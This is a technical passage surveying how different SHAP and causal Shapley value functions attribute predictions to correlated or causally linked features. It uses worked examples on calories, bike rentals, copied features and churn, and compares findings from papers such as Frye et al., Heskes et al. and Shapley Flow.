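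Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, wrote in *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a discussion on GitHub, that arguments from causal inference provide a different reason to break the dependence between features, even though assuming independence may seem like a terrible approximation. Lundberg regretted leaving this out of the final 2017 paper and said that the package now used the "interventional (causal)" method by default.

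In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues give the value function a new definition, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where S is the set of known features. They write that the do-notation improves on the motivation of the original method, and they describe the older procedure, which follows the branches of the trees, as an approximation to this quantity.

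In the GitHub discussion, Lundberg described a trade-off between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and did not conclude that the marginal rule is always best. If two features are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one, nobody can tell which one by running the model only on realistic inputs.

The package's documentation still mixes the two ideas. The entry for TreeExplainer says that SHAP values "rely on conditional expectations", then that the "interventional" option handles dependent features by "the rules dictated by causal inference". The calculation neither determines nor requires information about which features affect which, though a user could easily conclude from this wording that the software has worked that out. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the default has depended on whether the user supplies background data.

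Specialists use the word "interventional" in different ways. Taufiq and colleagues explain that E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] equals the marginal value function only if one separates the true features from the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do. Heskes and colleagues (2020) use the same expression without that separation, so in their version changing one feature can change others. Suppose a program scores applicants by income alone, and an extra year of education raises income. Adding a year to the education field leaves the score unchanged, so marginal SHAP gives education a share of zero. But if the applicant actually got another year of education, their income would rise, which would raise their score.

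## The view that attributions should follow the data

Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Supporters of conditional SHAP doubt that a model's output for such inputs explains anything. They want an attribution to measure how much we can learn from a feature's value about the prediction, or about the real outcome if the model is accurate. Most of them do not claim that these attributions are causal.

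### Inputs that never occur

Suppose a model predicts daily calorie needs from height and weight. Half the people in the data are 160 cm tall and weigh 60 kg, and the other half are 190 cm tall and weigh 90 kg. The model correctly predicts 2,000 calories for the first group and 2,800 for the second.

To explain the prediction for a tall person, marginal SHAP also runs the model on someone of 190 cm and 60 kg, and on someone of 160 cm and 90 kg. Call these two outputs a and b. The prediction is 400 calories above average, and the shares are

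height: 200 + (a − b)/4
weight: 200 − (a − b)/4

Nobody in the data has either build, so the training data did not determine a or b. If a is 2,800 and b is 2,000, the model depends on height alone, and height gets all 400. If a is 4,000 and b is 1,000, height gets 950 and weight gets −550, although the model is still right about everyone in the data. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 200 whatever a and b are.

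Real data are less extreme, but a few underlying factors often determine many features, so realistic inputs fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate the problem with images of handwritten digits. Keeping some pixels of one digit and filling in the rest from other images produces a jumble no one would write. They call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, because neural networks can produce erratic outputs on inputs unlike their training data.

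Someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on a feature can exploit marginal SHAP. Frye and colleagues compared two income models that made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people. Marginal SHAP gave sex zero attribution in one of them, while conditional SHAP explained the two models similarly.

A model's behavior on unusual inputs can still matter. If a new drug makes many tall people lighter, a model that relies on height and a model that relies on weight will start to give different outputs, and conditional SHAP could not have distinguished them beforehand. This is a good reason to look outside the data, but doing so works best when the model behaves regularly there, as a linear model does. With a neural network, marginal SHAP may mix a real reliance on height with arbitrary outputs like the 4,000 and 1,000 above.

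### What a feature's value tells us

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional rule in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that the value function should give the prediction we would expect from the model if we knew only some of the features. Of all guesses based on those features, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error.

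Frye and colleagues connect this to the real outcome. Suppose f(x) is the true probability of an outcome y for someone with features x. If we average it over the missing features as they occur alongside the known values k, we get

E[ f(X) | k ] = P(y | k)

which is the probability of the outcome given what we know. A conditional SHAP value is then the average change in that probability when we learn one more feature. The model has dropped out of the formula.

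No real model is perfect, so Frye and colleagues checked how closely this holds in practice. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten drugs, and used Shapley's formula to divide the gain in accuracy among the drugs. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional SHAP values, averaged over people. Conditional SHAP can therefore recover from one model roughly the results that the older methods obtained by retraining.

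Marginal SHAP values can be badly misleading when used to divide a model's accuracy among its features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify abalone as young or old from eight physical measurements, most of them tightly correlated. Marginal SHAP gave one measurement a large negative share of the network's accuracy, as if the network would do better without it, whereas the conditional shares were positive.

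The drawback is that any two accurate models get the same explanation. This suits a researcher who uses a model to summarize data, but not an auditor who wants to know which inputs a program uses. In the case of the moving company, conditional SHAP would give credit to gender because it is informative about lifting ability, even if the program did not use it. This would leave the company's business necessity defense unsettled.

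### Explaining an outlier

Sometimes, though, the auditor's question is about the data. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to identify these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation had to give the five largest shares to the first five features. Marginal SHAP failed on about a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and on two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often.

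A version with three features shows why. Suppose the features are all 0 or all 1, equally often, with extremely rare exceptions. The detector outputs 1 if the features are not all equal and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output for the record (0, 1, 1).

Under the conditional rule, nothing looks wrong until we know the first feature and at least one of the others. This is the glove market again, with the first feature as the left glove, so it gets 2/3 of the credit and the others get 1/6 each. The marginal rule fills in missing features from a random record. Half of these records are all 0, so knowing only that the second feature is 1 already produces a disagreement half the time. The first feature's share falls to 1/2, and the two ordinary features' shares rise to 1/4 each. With 20 features and some noise, an ordinary feature can easily get more credit than an odd one.

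Frye and colleagues call the marginal explanation "unambiguously incorrect". It does describe the program accurately, because forcing the second feature to 1 in a random record raises the detector's average output. But it is incorrect as an account of why the record is unusual, which is what someone who gets an alert from an outlier detector almost always wants to know. This is probably the best case for conditional SHAP, and it requires no claim about causes.

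### Estimating the missing values

Conditional SHAP requires estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones. Aas and colleagues, at the Norwegian Computing Center, proposed several ways to estimate this and built them into SHAPR, the package that Janzing and colleagues used for their conditional values.

One method assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, also called Gaussian, whose conditional averages have an exact formula. Suppose height averages 175 cm with a standard deviation of 10, weight averages 75 kg with a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.6. For someone 195 cm tall, the expected weight is

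75 + 0.6 × (15/10) × (195 − 175) = 93 kg

with a standard deviation of 12. The method draws missing weights from this distribution, whereas the marginal rule would draw them from one centered on 75 kg.

Incomes and bank balances rarely follow a normal distribution. A second method, the Gaussian copula, uses ranks to convert each feature to a normal scale, draws the missing values on that scale and converts them back. It preserves each feature's distribution and assumes only that the dependence between features is Gaussian.

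The third method, based on a kernel, makes no such assumption. It gives each training record a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between the record's values for the known features and those of the case being explained. It then fills in the missing features from these records and takes the weighted average of the predictions. The analyst chooses σ. If σ is small, only very similar records count, and there may be too few of them. If σ is very large, all records count equally and the result is marginal SHAP.

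Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with three or ten features, which were normally distributed, skewed or in two clusters. The models were linear or step-shaped. For a linear model with three normally distributed features, all the new methods beat the original KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features, the average error was 1.18 for KernelSHAP, 0.38 for the Gaussian method and 0.31 for the kernel method. A combination of the two new methods did best, at 0.20. It used the kernel method when at most three features were known and the Gaussian method otherwise, since few records match a person on many features at once.

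These errors are distances from the exact conditional values, so the simulations show which method estimates conditional SHAP best, but not that conditional SHAP is the right target. Janzing and colleagues' experiments likewise assume that their own preferred target is the right one.

TreeSHAP's older procedure, which follows the branches of the trees, was supposed to account for dependence between features, but its error with the ten skewed features was also 1.18. Frye and colleagues likewise found that its values roughly matched the marginal ones in the LSD data but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on such features first. An analyst who omits background data to get conditional SHAP will probably get a poor approximation of it.

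Frye and colleagues offer two estimators for larger problems. The first trains a generative model to fill in missing features realistically, and the analyst can reuse it for any model of the same data. The second trains a new model to predict the original model's output directly from incomplete inputs. It was more accurate on all four datasets, with a mean squared error of 0.0441 on the LSD data against a theoretical minimum of 0.0436. It also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model, but the analyst has to retrain it for each model.

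Critics reply that this replaces one untested model with another, and Taufiq and colleagues argue that the new one is even harder to train than the original. If the second model is wrong about rare combinations, its mistakes enter the explanation just as the arbitrary calorie figures did. The LSD data are also an easy case because they have only ten features, all yes-or-no, so Frye and colleagues could estimate the conditional averages directly from records with matching values.

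### When the choice changes the answer

Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of people's bank balances and transactions. The two versions of SHAP nearly agreed for features that were almost independent of the rest, but differed greatly for highly dependent ones. They then sorted the features into twelve correlated groups and added up the shares within each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their combined method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The example can't show which method is better, because nobody knows the correct values for this customer and the two methods estimate different quantities. It does show that a bank could give a customer opposite explanations without making a calculation error.

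Grouping correlated features sometimes removes the disagreement. In the calorie example, height and weight together get 400 under either rule. In the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the two correlated features together get 5 points, however the rules divide them. Grouping did not help the mortgage customer, presumably because features in different groups were still dependent.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on whether the user needs an explanation that is "true to the model" or "true to the data". They study linear models because both versions are easy to analyze there. The average prediction of a linear model is its prediction for the average input, so conditional SHAP requires only the average of the missing features given the known ones. If the features are normally distributed, most of the calculation is the same for every person. The time this shared part takes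 grows exponentially with the number of features, but one does it only once and can then explain any number of predictions quickly. When Chen and colleagues sampled subsets of features to save time, their estimates converged more slowly when the features were more strongly correlated.

Their loan example favors marginal SHAP, since the applicant wants to change the output of a particular program. For their other example, they took real measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP.

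If the lasso picks a gene that merely correlates with a true cause instead of the cause itself, marginal SHAP gives the true cause no credit. Conditional SHAP gives credit to both, so the true cause at least gets onto the list of genes to test in the laboratory. The correlated gene gets onto the list too, which is acceptable for a shortlist but not for a claim about causes. The simulation is also a favorable case, because all the causes are among the measured genes and each acts directly on the response.

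Chen and colleagues also tried a faster method. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and ranked the genes by marginal SHAP. This worked about as well as the lasso with conditional SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. The gene example therefore supports spreading credit among correlated features, but not necessarily through conditional SHAP.

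Conditional SHAP credits inputs the model doesn't use, so it can reveal hidden reliance on a sensitive feature. But Chen and colleagues concede that one could also find stand-ins for that feature by simply checking which inputs correlate with it.

### Discarding the impossible cases

Taufiq and colleagues try to keep the benefits of both versions. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

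where Z is a region of realistic inputs, such as the densest region that contains 99.9 percent of the data. One way to compute it is to fill in the missing features as marginal SHAP does, discard any input outside Z and average the rest. For a man of 195 cm, the method would discard a weight of 45 kg. It would keep 75 kg, and count it as often as it occurs in the whole population and not as often as it occurs among very tall men. This is how it differs from conditional SHAP.

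Taufiq and colleagues ran a test using two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that equals the first feature. Marginal SHAP never ranked the unused second feature first, while ManifoldShap did for 4 percent of 500 records and conditional SHAP for more than 30 percent. They then changed the function only outside the realistic region. Marginal SHAP now ranked the second feature first for more than half the records, compared with about 10 percent for ManifoldShap. They treat the marginal SHAP values of the original function as the truth, so the first comparison automatically favors marginal SHAP. The second is more informative because it shows how much marginal SHAP values can change when the model's behavior on almost all real cases stays the same.

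ManifoldShap is guaranteed to give an unused feature zero only if Z is a box, meaning that each feature has the same realistic range whatever the values of the others. Correlated features don't form a box. In the calorie example, discarding the two impossible builds leaves only the two real ones, so height and weight get 200 each, as under conditional SHAP. A larger Z brings the values closer to marginal SHAP but includes more unrealistic inputs, and no calculation can determine how large Z should be.

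An earlier compromise multiplies each prediction by the probability density of its input, so that rare inputs have little effect on the attributions. Taufiq and colleagues show that this method can give zero attribution to the only feature a function depends on. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and f = exp(x₁²/2), the density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2). The product of f and the density then depends only on x₂, so x₁ receives an attribution of zero.

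### Advice in 2026

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat the two versions as answers to different questions. Marginal SHAP is for asking how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to another value, while conditional SHAP is for asking how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. Raskutti and colleagues take a similar approach to the meanings of importance.

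For models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlation is "structural and meaningful", for example when two columns are functionally related. This is sensible for a column such as the ratio of debt to income, because changing income while leaving the debt and the ratio alone creates an inconsistent record. But the advice rests on papers from 2019 and 2020, and Sarpong and Commey don't say how strong a correlation has to be before it matters.

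Their firmer recommendation is a ten-item reporting checklist, in which researchers state which value function they used and which known problems apply. In their credit-model example, researchers have to report the 0.71 correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio. Researchers need to describe value functions carefully, because the names are easy to confuse. The survey itself describes Frye and colleagues' method as computing the marginal quantity on realistic inputs, which is closer to ManifoldShap, but Frye and colleagues' formula is the ordinary conditional expectation.

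Sarpong and Commey consider the debate still open, partly because nobody has settled how to check the extra model that conditional methods need. An analyst who is unsure which version to use can compute both. If the two versions rank the important features the same way, the choice makes little difference to the conclusion. If they don't, the correlations of the features on which they differ need a closer look.

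## The view that a causal graph must be added to explain the model

Marginal and conditional SHAP both ignore which features cause which. If a program scores loan applicants on income alone, marginal SHAP gives education no credit, even if education raises income. Conditional SHAP gives education some credit, but it would give just as much to owning an expensive car if that were equally correlated with income, although buying a car doesn't raise income. Some researchers want to credit education but not the car. They still explain the model's output, but they add a causal graph of the features so that credit can pass only from effects back to their causes.

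Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, distinguishes the question of why a model predicted cancer from the question "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" In Basu's example, genes influence smoking, smoking causes lung cancer, and cancer causes chest pain. If smoking is the model's only input, it is the whole answer to the first question. The answer to the second also includes genes, which affect the prediction through smoking, but not chest pain, which has no effect on smoking.

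### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change only the orders in which features arrive. (Christopher Frye also led the work on the data manifold.) Their formula is

φᵢ = Σ w(π) [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it) ]

where the sum runs over all orders π and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. Asymmetric Shapley values give zero weight to every order in which an effect comes before a known cause, and equal weight to the rest. The value function v is the conditional one.

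This gives up one of Shapley's four conditions, that players who contribute equally receive equal shares. Frye and colleagues think this condition is too strict for explanations. If one feature completely determines another, the two are equally informative, so conditional SHAP must divide the credit equally between them. Someone who knows which feature is the cause might prefer to give it all the credit.

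The graph need not be complete. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the method to groups of features. In its example with three groups, G must come before D and C can come anywhere, which leaves three of the six orders: GDC, GCD and CGD. Leaving out orders can also save computation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove that when one feature causes all the others and there are no other links between features, asymmetric values for simple models such as decision trees take polynomial time to compute, while ordinary conditional values are intractable.

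Frye and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, occupation and marital status. Only one in 495 orderings of the features puts those four first. Sex had a fairly small conditional SHAP value but the largest asymmetric value, and accounted for about 3 percentage points of the network's 85 percent accuracy. That is a lot, because always guessing the more common class would already be right 76 percent of the time.

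The result shows that sex predicts much of the information the network uses from marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. It is less clear that this is a causal effect, because the method still uses conditional averages and the order only determines how shared information is attributed to features. This matters little for sex, which nothing else in the data could have caused, but more for native country, since people who emigrate may differ from those who stay in ways that also affect income.

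The causal order can also be reversed. To test for discrimination in college admissions, Frye and colleagues placed the applicant's choice of department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what department left unexplained. They simulated two colleges. In one, 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women got in, but only because women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. Gender got almost no credit in the first college and a clearly nonzero share in the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not have distinguished the two colleges, because the networks for both used all the features. However, the test could wrongly indicate discrimination if something unrecorded, such as ambition, influenced both the choice of department and admission. Department would then be a collider, and holding it fixed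 would link gender to ambition.

### Forcing a feature and letting its effects follow

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the do-operator acts on the real features, so setting one feature to a value changes the distribution of its effects but not the distribution of its causes. Because every ordering of the features has equal weight, all four of Shapley's conditions still hold for the game v.

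The main example for this view is bike rental, where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects rentals. Suppose a model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree and ignores the date. The average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 16 in October and 5 in December. For two days at 13 degrees, one in October and one in December, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average.

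For the October day, forcing the season alone raises the expected temperature to 16 degrees, which adds 100 rentals. Forcing the temperature to 13 then removes 300. In the other order, forcing the temperature removes 200 rentals and forcing the season adds none. Causal Shapley values average the two orders, while asymmetric values use only the season-first order.

| Method | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
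|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal Shapley values | +50 | −250 | −500 | +300 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | +100 | −300 | −1,000 | +800 |

Marginal SHAP gives both days the same explanation. The other two methods show that 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December, which is closer to how most people would explain the rentals.

Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average output when a feature takes its actual value and the features still missing keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In this example, the season's share is entirely indirect and the temperature's is entirely direct.

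To show what the graph contributes, they take a linear model that reads only the second of two features, f = βx₂. Both features average zero, and the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁. The same data could come from four different causal structures, and the causal Shapley value of the unused feature x₁ depends on which is correct:

- **Chain.** X₁ causes X₂, as season causes temperature. The unused feature gets ½αβx₁, all of it indirect.
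- **Fork.** X₂ causes X₁. If the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season, the temperature gets zero.
- **Confounder.** A hidden variable causes both, as genes might cause both obesity and sleep apnea. The unused feature gets zero.
- **Cycle.** Each causes the other, as obesity and sleep apnea may do. The unused feature gets ½αβx₁ again.

Marginal SHAP gives x₁ zero in all four cases, and conditional SHAP gives it ½αβx₁. Asymmetric values give it αβx₁ in the chain and zero in the fork, but ½αβx₁ for both the confounder and the cycle, because neither determines which feature comes first. In every case x₂ gets the rest of βx₂. Heskes and colleagues count the asymmetric result for the confounder as a mistake, since changing X₁ would not change X₂, and they are right if the aim is to report effects.

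Their experiment used real rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained a model on seven features and specified a causal order in which the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. As in the simplified example, marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, asymmetric values emphasized the season, and causal Shapley values fell in between.

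Nobody knows the correct shares for those days, so the comparison shows how the methods differ but not which is right. Heskes and colleagues prefer the middle answer because it fits psychological theories of how people explain events. They did not test this with users. They also assumed that the features follow a joint normal distribution. This can't be true, because two of the features encode the season as a sine and a cosine of the date, and those pairs of values always lie on a circle.

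### Credit for arrows

With either method, credit given to a feature's cause is taken from the feature itself, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to in *Shapley Flow*. They imagine a model, based on Pearl's sprinkler example, that predicts whether the pavement is slippery from only the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement. Marginal SHAP gives no credit to the season, which influences the sprinkler. Asymmetric values give the season all the credit, although changing the sprinkler would also affect the output. Causal Shapley values divide the credit, so the sprinkler looks less important just because the season is included as a feature.

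Shapley Flow credits the arrows of the graph instead of the features. Each arrow carries a cause's value to its effect. At first, every arrow carries a value from a background case. The algorithm then follows one path at a time from a root of the graph to the output, replaces the background values along the path with the actual ones, and credits the change in output to every arrow on the path. Finally, it averages the credits over the orders in which it can follow the paths.

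If education adds 10 points to a credit score by raising income, the arrows from education to income and from income to the score each get 10 points. This doesn't count the points twice, because the two arrows are stages of one route. The credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out, so any line that cuts the graph between the roots and the output crosses arrows whose credits add up to the same total.

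Wang and colleagues tested this with linear models on random graphs and on a health survey of 9,932 people. They compared each method's attributions with each feature's true direct and total effects on the output, calling the total effect "indirect". Shapley Flow matched both exactly. Marginal SHAP matched the direct effects exactly but missed the total effects by 0.8 on average in the survey, and asymmetric values missed the total effects by 0.6. However, Shapley Flow gives two numbers for each feature, the credit of its arrow into the model and the sum of all its outgoing arrows. A method that gives one number per feature can't match both effects unless they are equal.

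A more revealing example from the same survey explains the predicted mortality risk of a 40-year-old relative to a background case aged 35. Marginal SHAP and asymmetric values attributed increases in risk of 0.1 and 0.16 to the greater age. Conditional SHAP gave age −0.26, as if being older were protective. This person had little magnesium in their blood, which is typical of people older than 40. When magnesium came first, the expected risk was therefore that of someone older, and adding the real age lowered it. Orders that place age first avoid this. The graph needs to show only that magnesium doesn't affect age, which nobody would dispute.

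*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single share per feature. Its method, DAG-SHAP, also works on arrows. An edge intervention fixes the value that one arrow carries without changing the cause's other arrows. DAG-SHAP applies these interventions one at a time, taking the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it. A feature's share is the sum of what its outgoing arrows add, and the shares add up to the prediction minus the average.

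They illustrate it with a feature X₁ and a noise term, each random between 0 and 1. X₂ is the sum of the two, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂, which is always X₂. For the input (1, 2), the output is 2 and the average output is 1. Causal Shapley values give X₁ 1/4 and X₂ 3/4, because in half of the orders X₂ is set to 2 first and gets credit for the whole increase, including the part that came from X₁. Edge interventions give each feature 1/2, since X₁ and the noise are equally far above their averages. Sun and colleagues report 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, but they start from an output of 0 when nothing is fixed and use random values after that, which adds 1 to the value for X₁.

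In their experiments, DAG-SHAP came closest to the reference values on one synthetic and two real datasets. With a neural network on the synthetic data, its mean error was 6.8, compared with 19.8 for marginal SHAP, 58.8 for causal Shapley values and 78.9 for asymmetric Shapley values. They obtained the reference values by splitting each cause into copies with one arrow each and computing asymmetric values on the enlarged graph. DAG-SHAP's first place isn't surprising, because they chose this construction for having the properties that DAG-SHAP was designed to have. It is more surprising that marginal SHAP, which uses no graph, came closer than the two older methods that use one. The graph-based methods also differed from one another, so agreeing on the graph doesn't settle how to divide the credit.

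### The copied feature with a graph

In the copied-feature example, the model uses only x₁, and the difference to divide between the features for the input (1, 1) is 1/2. The data cannot show which feature is the copy, but these methods require the user to specify it.

If X₁ causes X₂, then forcing X₂ to 1 leaves X₁ random, and the average output stays at 1/2. X₂ adds nothing in either order, so the causal Shapley values are (1/2, 0). If X₂ causes X₁, then forcing X₂ to 1 also sets X₁ to 1, and the average output rises to 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives (1/4, 1/4). Asymmetric Shapley values count only the order that starts with X₂, so they are (0, 1/2).

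| Method | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | A hidden variable causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional SHAP | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Causal Shapley values | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Shapley Flow, adding up outgoing arrows | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) |
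| DAG-SHAP | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) |

The model and the data are the same throughout the table. When X₂ is the cause, asymmetric values and DAG-SHAP assign all the credit to X₂, which the model doesn't use, and none to X₁, which it does. Marginal SHAP does the reverse. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to change the output by editing the record has to edit x₁, while someone who can change the real quantities and wants the change to last should start with X₂.

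Shapley Flow assigns one half to each of two successive arrows on the same path, so the credits add up to 1, twice the difference to be explained. Sun and colleagues consider this a defect. It is harmless to a reader who looks at the graph, but it could mislead one who sees only a list of features.

### Where does the graph come from?

If an arrow in the graph is drawn backwards, the credit in the table can move from one feature to the other, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the method's benefits, and they advise users to have an expert verify that information. Heskes and colleagues say it is hardly realistic to expect a complete causal model. Wang and colleagues say they based the health survey's graph on their own limited understanding, and they call the graph an oversimplification.

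Users can give less than a full causal graph. *shapr* (2025) describes software that computes both causal and asymmetric Shapley values. The user sorts the features into causally ordered groups and, for causal values, marks the groups whose members share a hidden cause. This is manageable for season and weather, and easy for a time series, where earlier values precede later ones. It is much harder for income, debt and employment, which influence each other over many years.

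Another option is to learn the graph from data, as *Causal SHAP* (2025) does with the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence. This can work when there are enough such patterns, but two copies of one feature provide none. Any mistakes in the learned graph also carry over to explanations based on it.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests how much such mistakes affect a related attribution method by removing, adding or reversing 25, 50 or 75 percent of the arrows in a gene network and a synthetic graph. Adding arrows did little harm, but removing or reversing them made the attributions worse. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists should therefore probably include it, at least with that method, but uncertainty about its direction is more serious.

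*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. Users give each feature a weight that makes it arrive earlier or later, within the limits set by the graph, and then vary the weights to see which shares are unstable. But no choice of weights can remove or reverse an arrow in the graph, so the check can't reveal mistakes in it.

Defenders reply that leaving out the graph is also a causal assumption. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal Shapley values equal marginal SHAP if hidden causes explain all the dependence between features, and equal conditional SHAP if all the features influence each other. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that they only state assumptions that other methods leave implicit. This is a good reply to anyone who reads marginal SHAP values as effects of real circumstances, but not to Janzing and colleagues, who don't read them that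 way.

### The price of dropping symmetry

Asymmetric values can change abruptly when an arrow with no causal effect is added to the graph. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. Neither feature is informative without the other, so when the output is 1 they get 1/4 each. Adding an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂ changes the asymmetric values to (0, 1/2), because X₁ must then come first and is uninformative alone. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

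Sun and colleagues similarly object that a cause can never get credit for working together with its effects. DAG-SHAP reduces this problem, since the direct arrow from X₁ to the output may come after the arrow from X₂. Some of the problem remains because X₁ comes last in only one of the three permitted orders, so the shares become 1/6 and 1/3.

### Credit for unused features, again

Like conditional SHAP, causal Shapley values can credit features the model doesn't use, but they do this by design. An auditor of the moving company's program would object for the same reason, since gender gets a share if it affects lifting ability. Splitting each share into direct and indirect effects helps because the direct effect of an unused feature is always zero, so an auditor could look only at the direct effects. A policymaker could look at both.

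The direct effects are still not marginal SHAP values. In the December example, a temperature of 13 degrees had a direct effect of +300, although the model predicts fewer rentals at 13 degrees than at the yearly average of 15. The effect is positive because, in half of the feature orderings, the method took the season into account before adding the temperature.

Shares also depend on how far back the graph goes. Basu notes that adding the parents' genes to the graph changes the shares of a patient's own genes and smoking, even though the model is the same. In the copied-feature example with X₂ as the cause, each feature gets 1/4. If we add a third copy that causes X₂, each of the three gets 1/6. The feature that the model uses can lose most of its credit if the graph includes many of its ancestors. Shapley Flow avoids this because it doesn't divide credit among successive arrows, which is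 a good reason to prefer it when the graph is small enough to read.

Even with a causal graph of the features, Shapley values still explain the model rather than the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a model that predicts diabetes from blood glucose and from the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast. Carbohydrates raise glucose, so a good model subtracts their effect. If breakfast is set first, its direct and indirect effects on the output cancel out. If glucose is set first and stays fixed, a bigger breakfast lowers the predicted risk. Causal Shapley values average the two orders, so a big breakfast gets a negative value. This describes the model accurately, but a patient who read it as medical advice would conclude that eating more carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

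## The view that the outcome, not the model, needs explaining

A patient who asks what raises the risk of diabetes is asking about diabetes, not about a model's predictions. Several researchers therefore replace the prediction f(X) in Shapley's formula with the real outcome Y. Their definitions do not involve a trained model, although estimating the values usually requires fitting several. They disagree about whether a feature should get credit for being evidence of the outcome or only for causing it.

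### Forcing the features and watching the outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, imagine a video streaming company that wants to know why its customers stay. The company has records of monthly usage, discounts, bug reports and other features, but it can't edit its customers as it could edit the inputs to a program. Jung and colleagues define do-Shapley values by applying Shapley's formula to

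v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This is the value function of causal Shapley values with the outcome in place of the model's output.

The replacement can reverse the sign of a feature's share. Suppose half of a company's customers are heavy users and half are light users. A bug affects 80 percent of heavy users and 20 percent of light users. Without the bug, 90 percent of heavy users and 50 percent of light users renew, and the bug lowers each rate by 10 points. Because most affected customers are heavy users, 72 percent of affected customers renew, compared with 65 percent of all customers. A model that uses only the bug reports predicts 72 percent for an affected customer, and all the earlier versions of SHAP give the bug a share of +7 points. But if the company forced the bug on everyone, only 60 percent would renew, so the bug's do-Shapley value is −5 points.

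To get the figure of 60 percent from its records, the company has to adjust for usage, as Pearl adjusted for the season. If it never recorded usage, it can't get the figure from data on bugs and renewals, however much it collects. Jung and colleagues assume that the analyst has a causal graph that marks such hidden common causes, and that the outcome comes last in the causal order. Shapley's formula requires the effect of forcing every subset of features, and there are too many subsets to check separately whether the data determine each effect. Jung and colleagues prove that the data determine all the effects if no chain of hidden common causes links a variable to one of its own direct effects, which the analyst can quickly check on the graph. The analyst can then estimate the values by reweighting the records, by predicting the outcome from the features, or by a combination of the two that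 tolerates more error in the fitted models.

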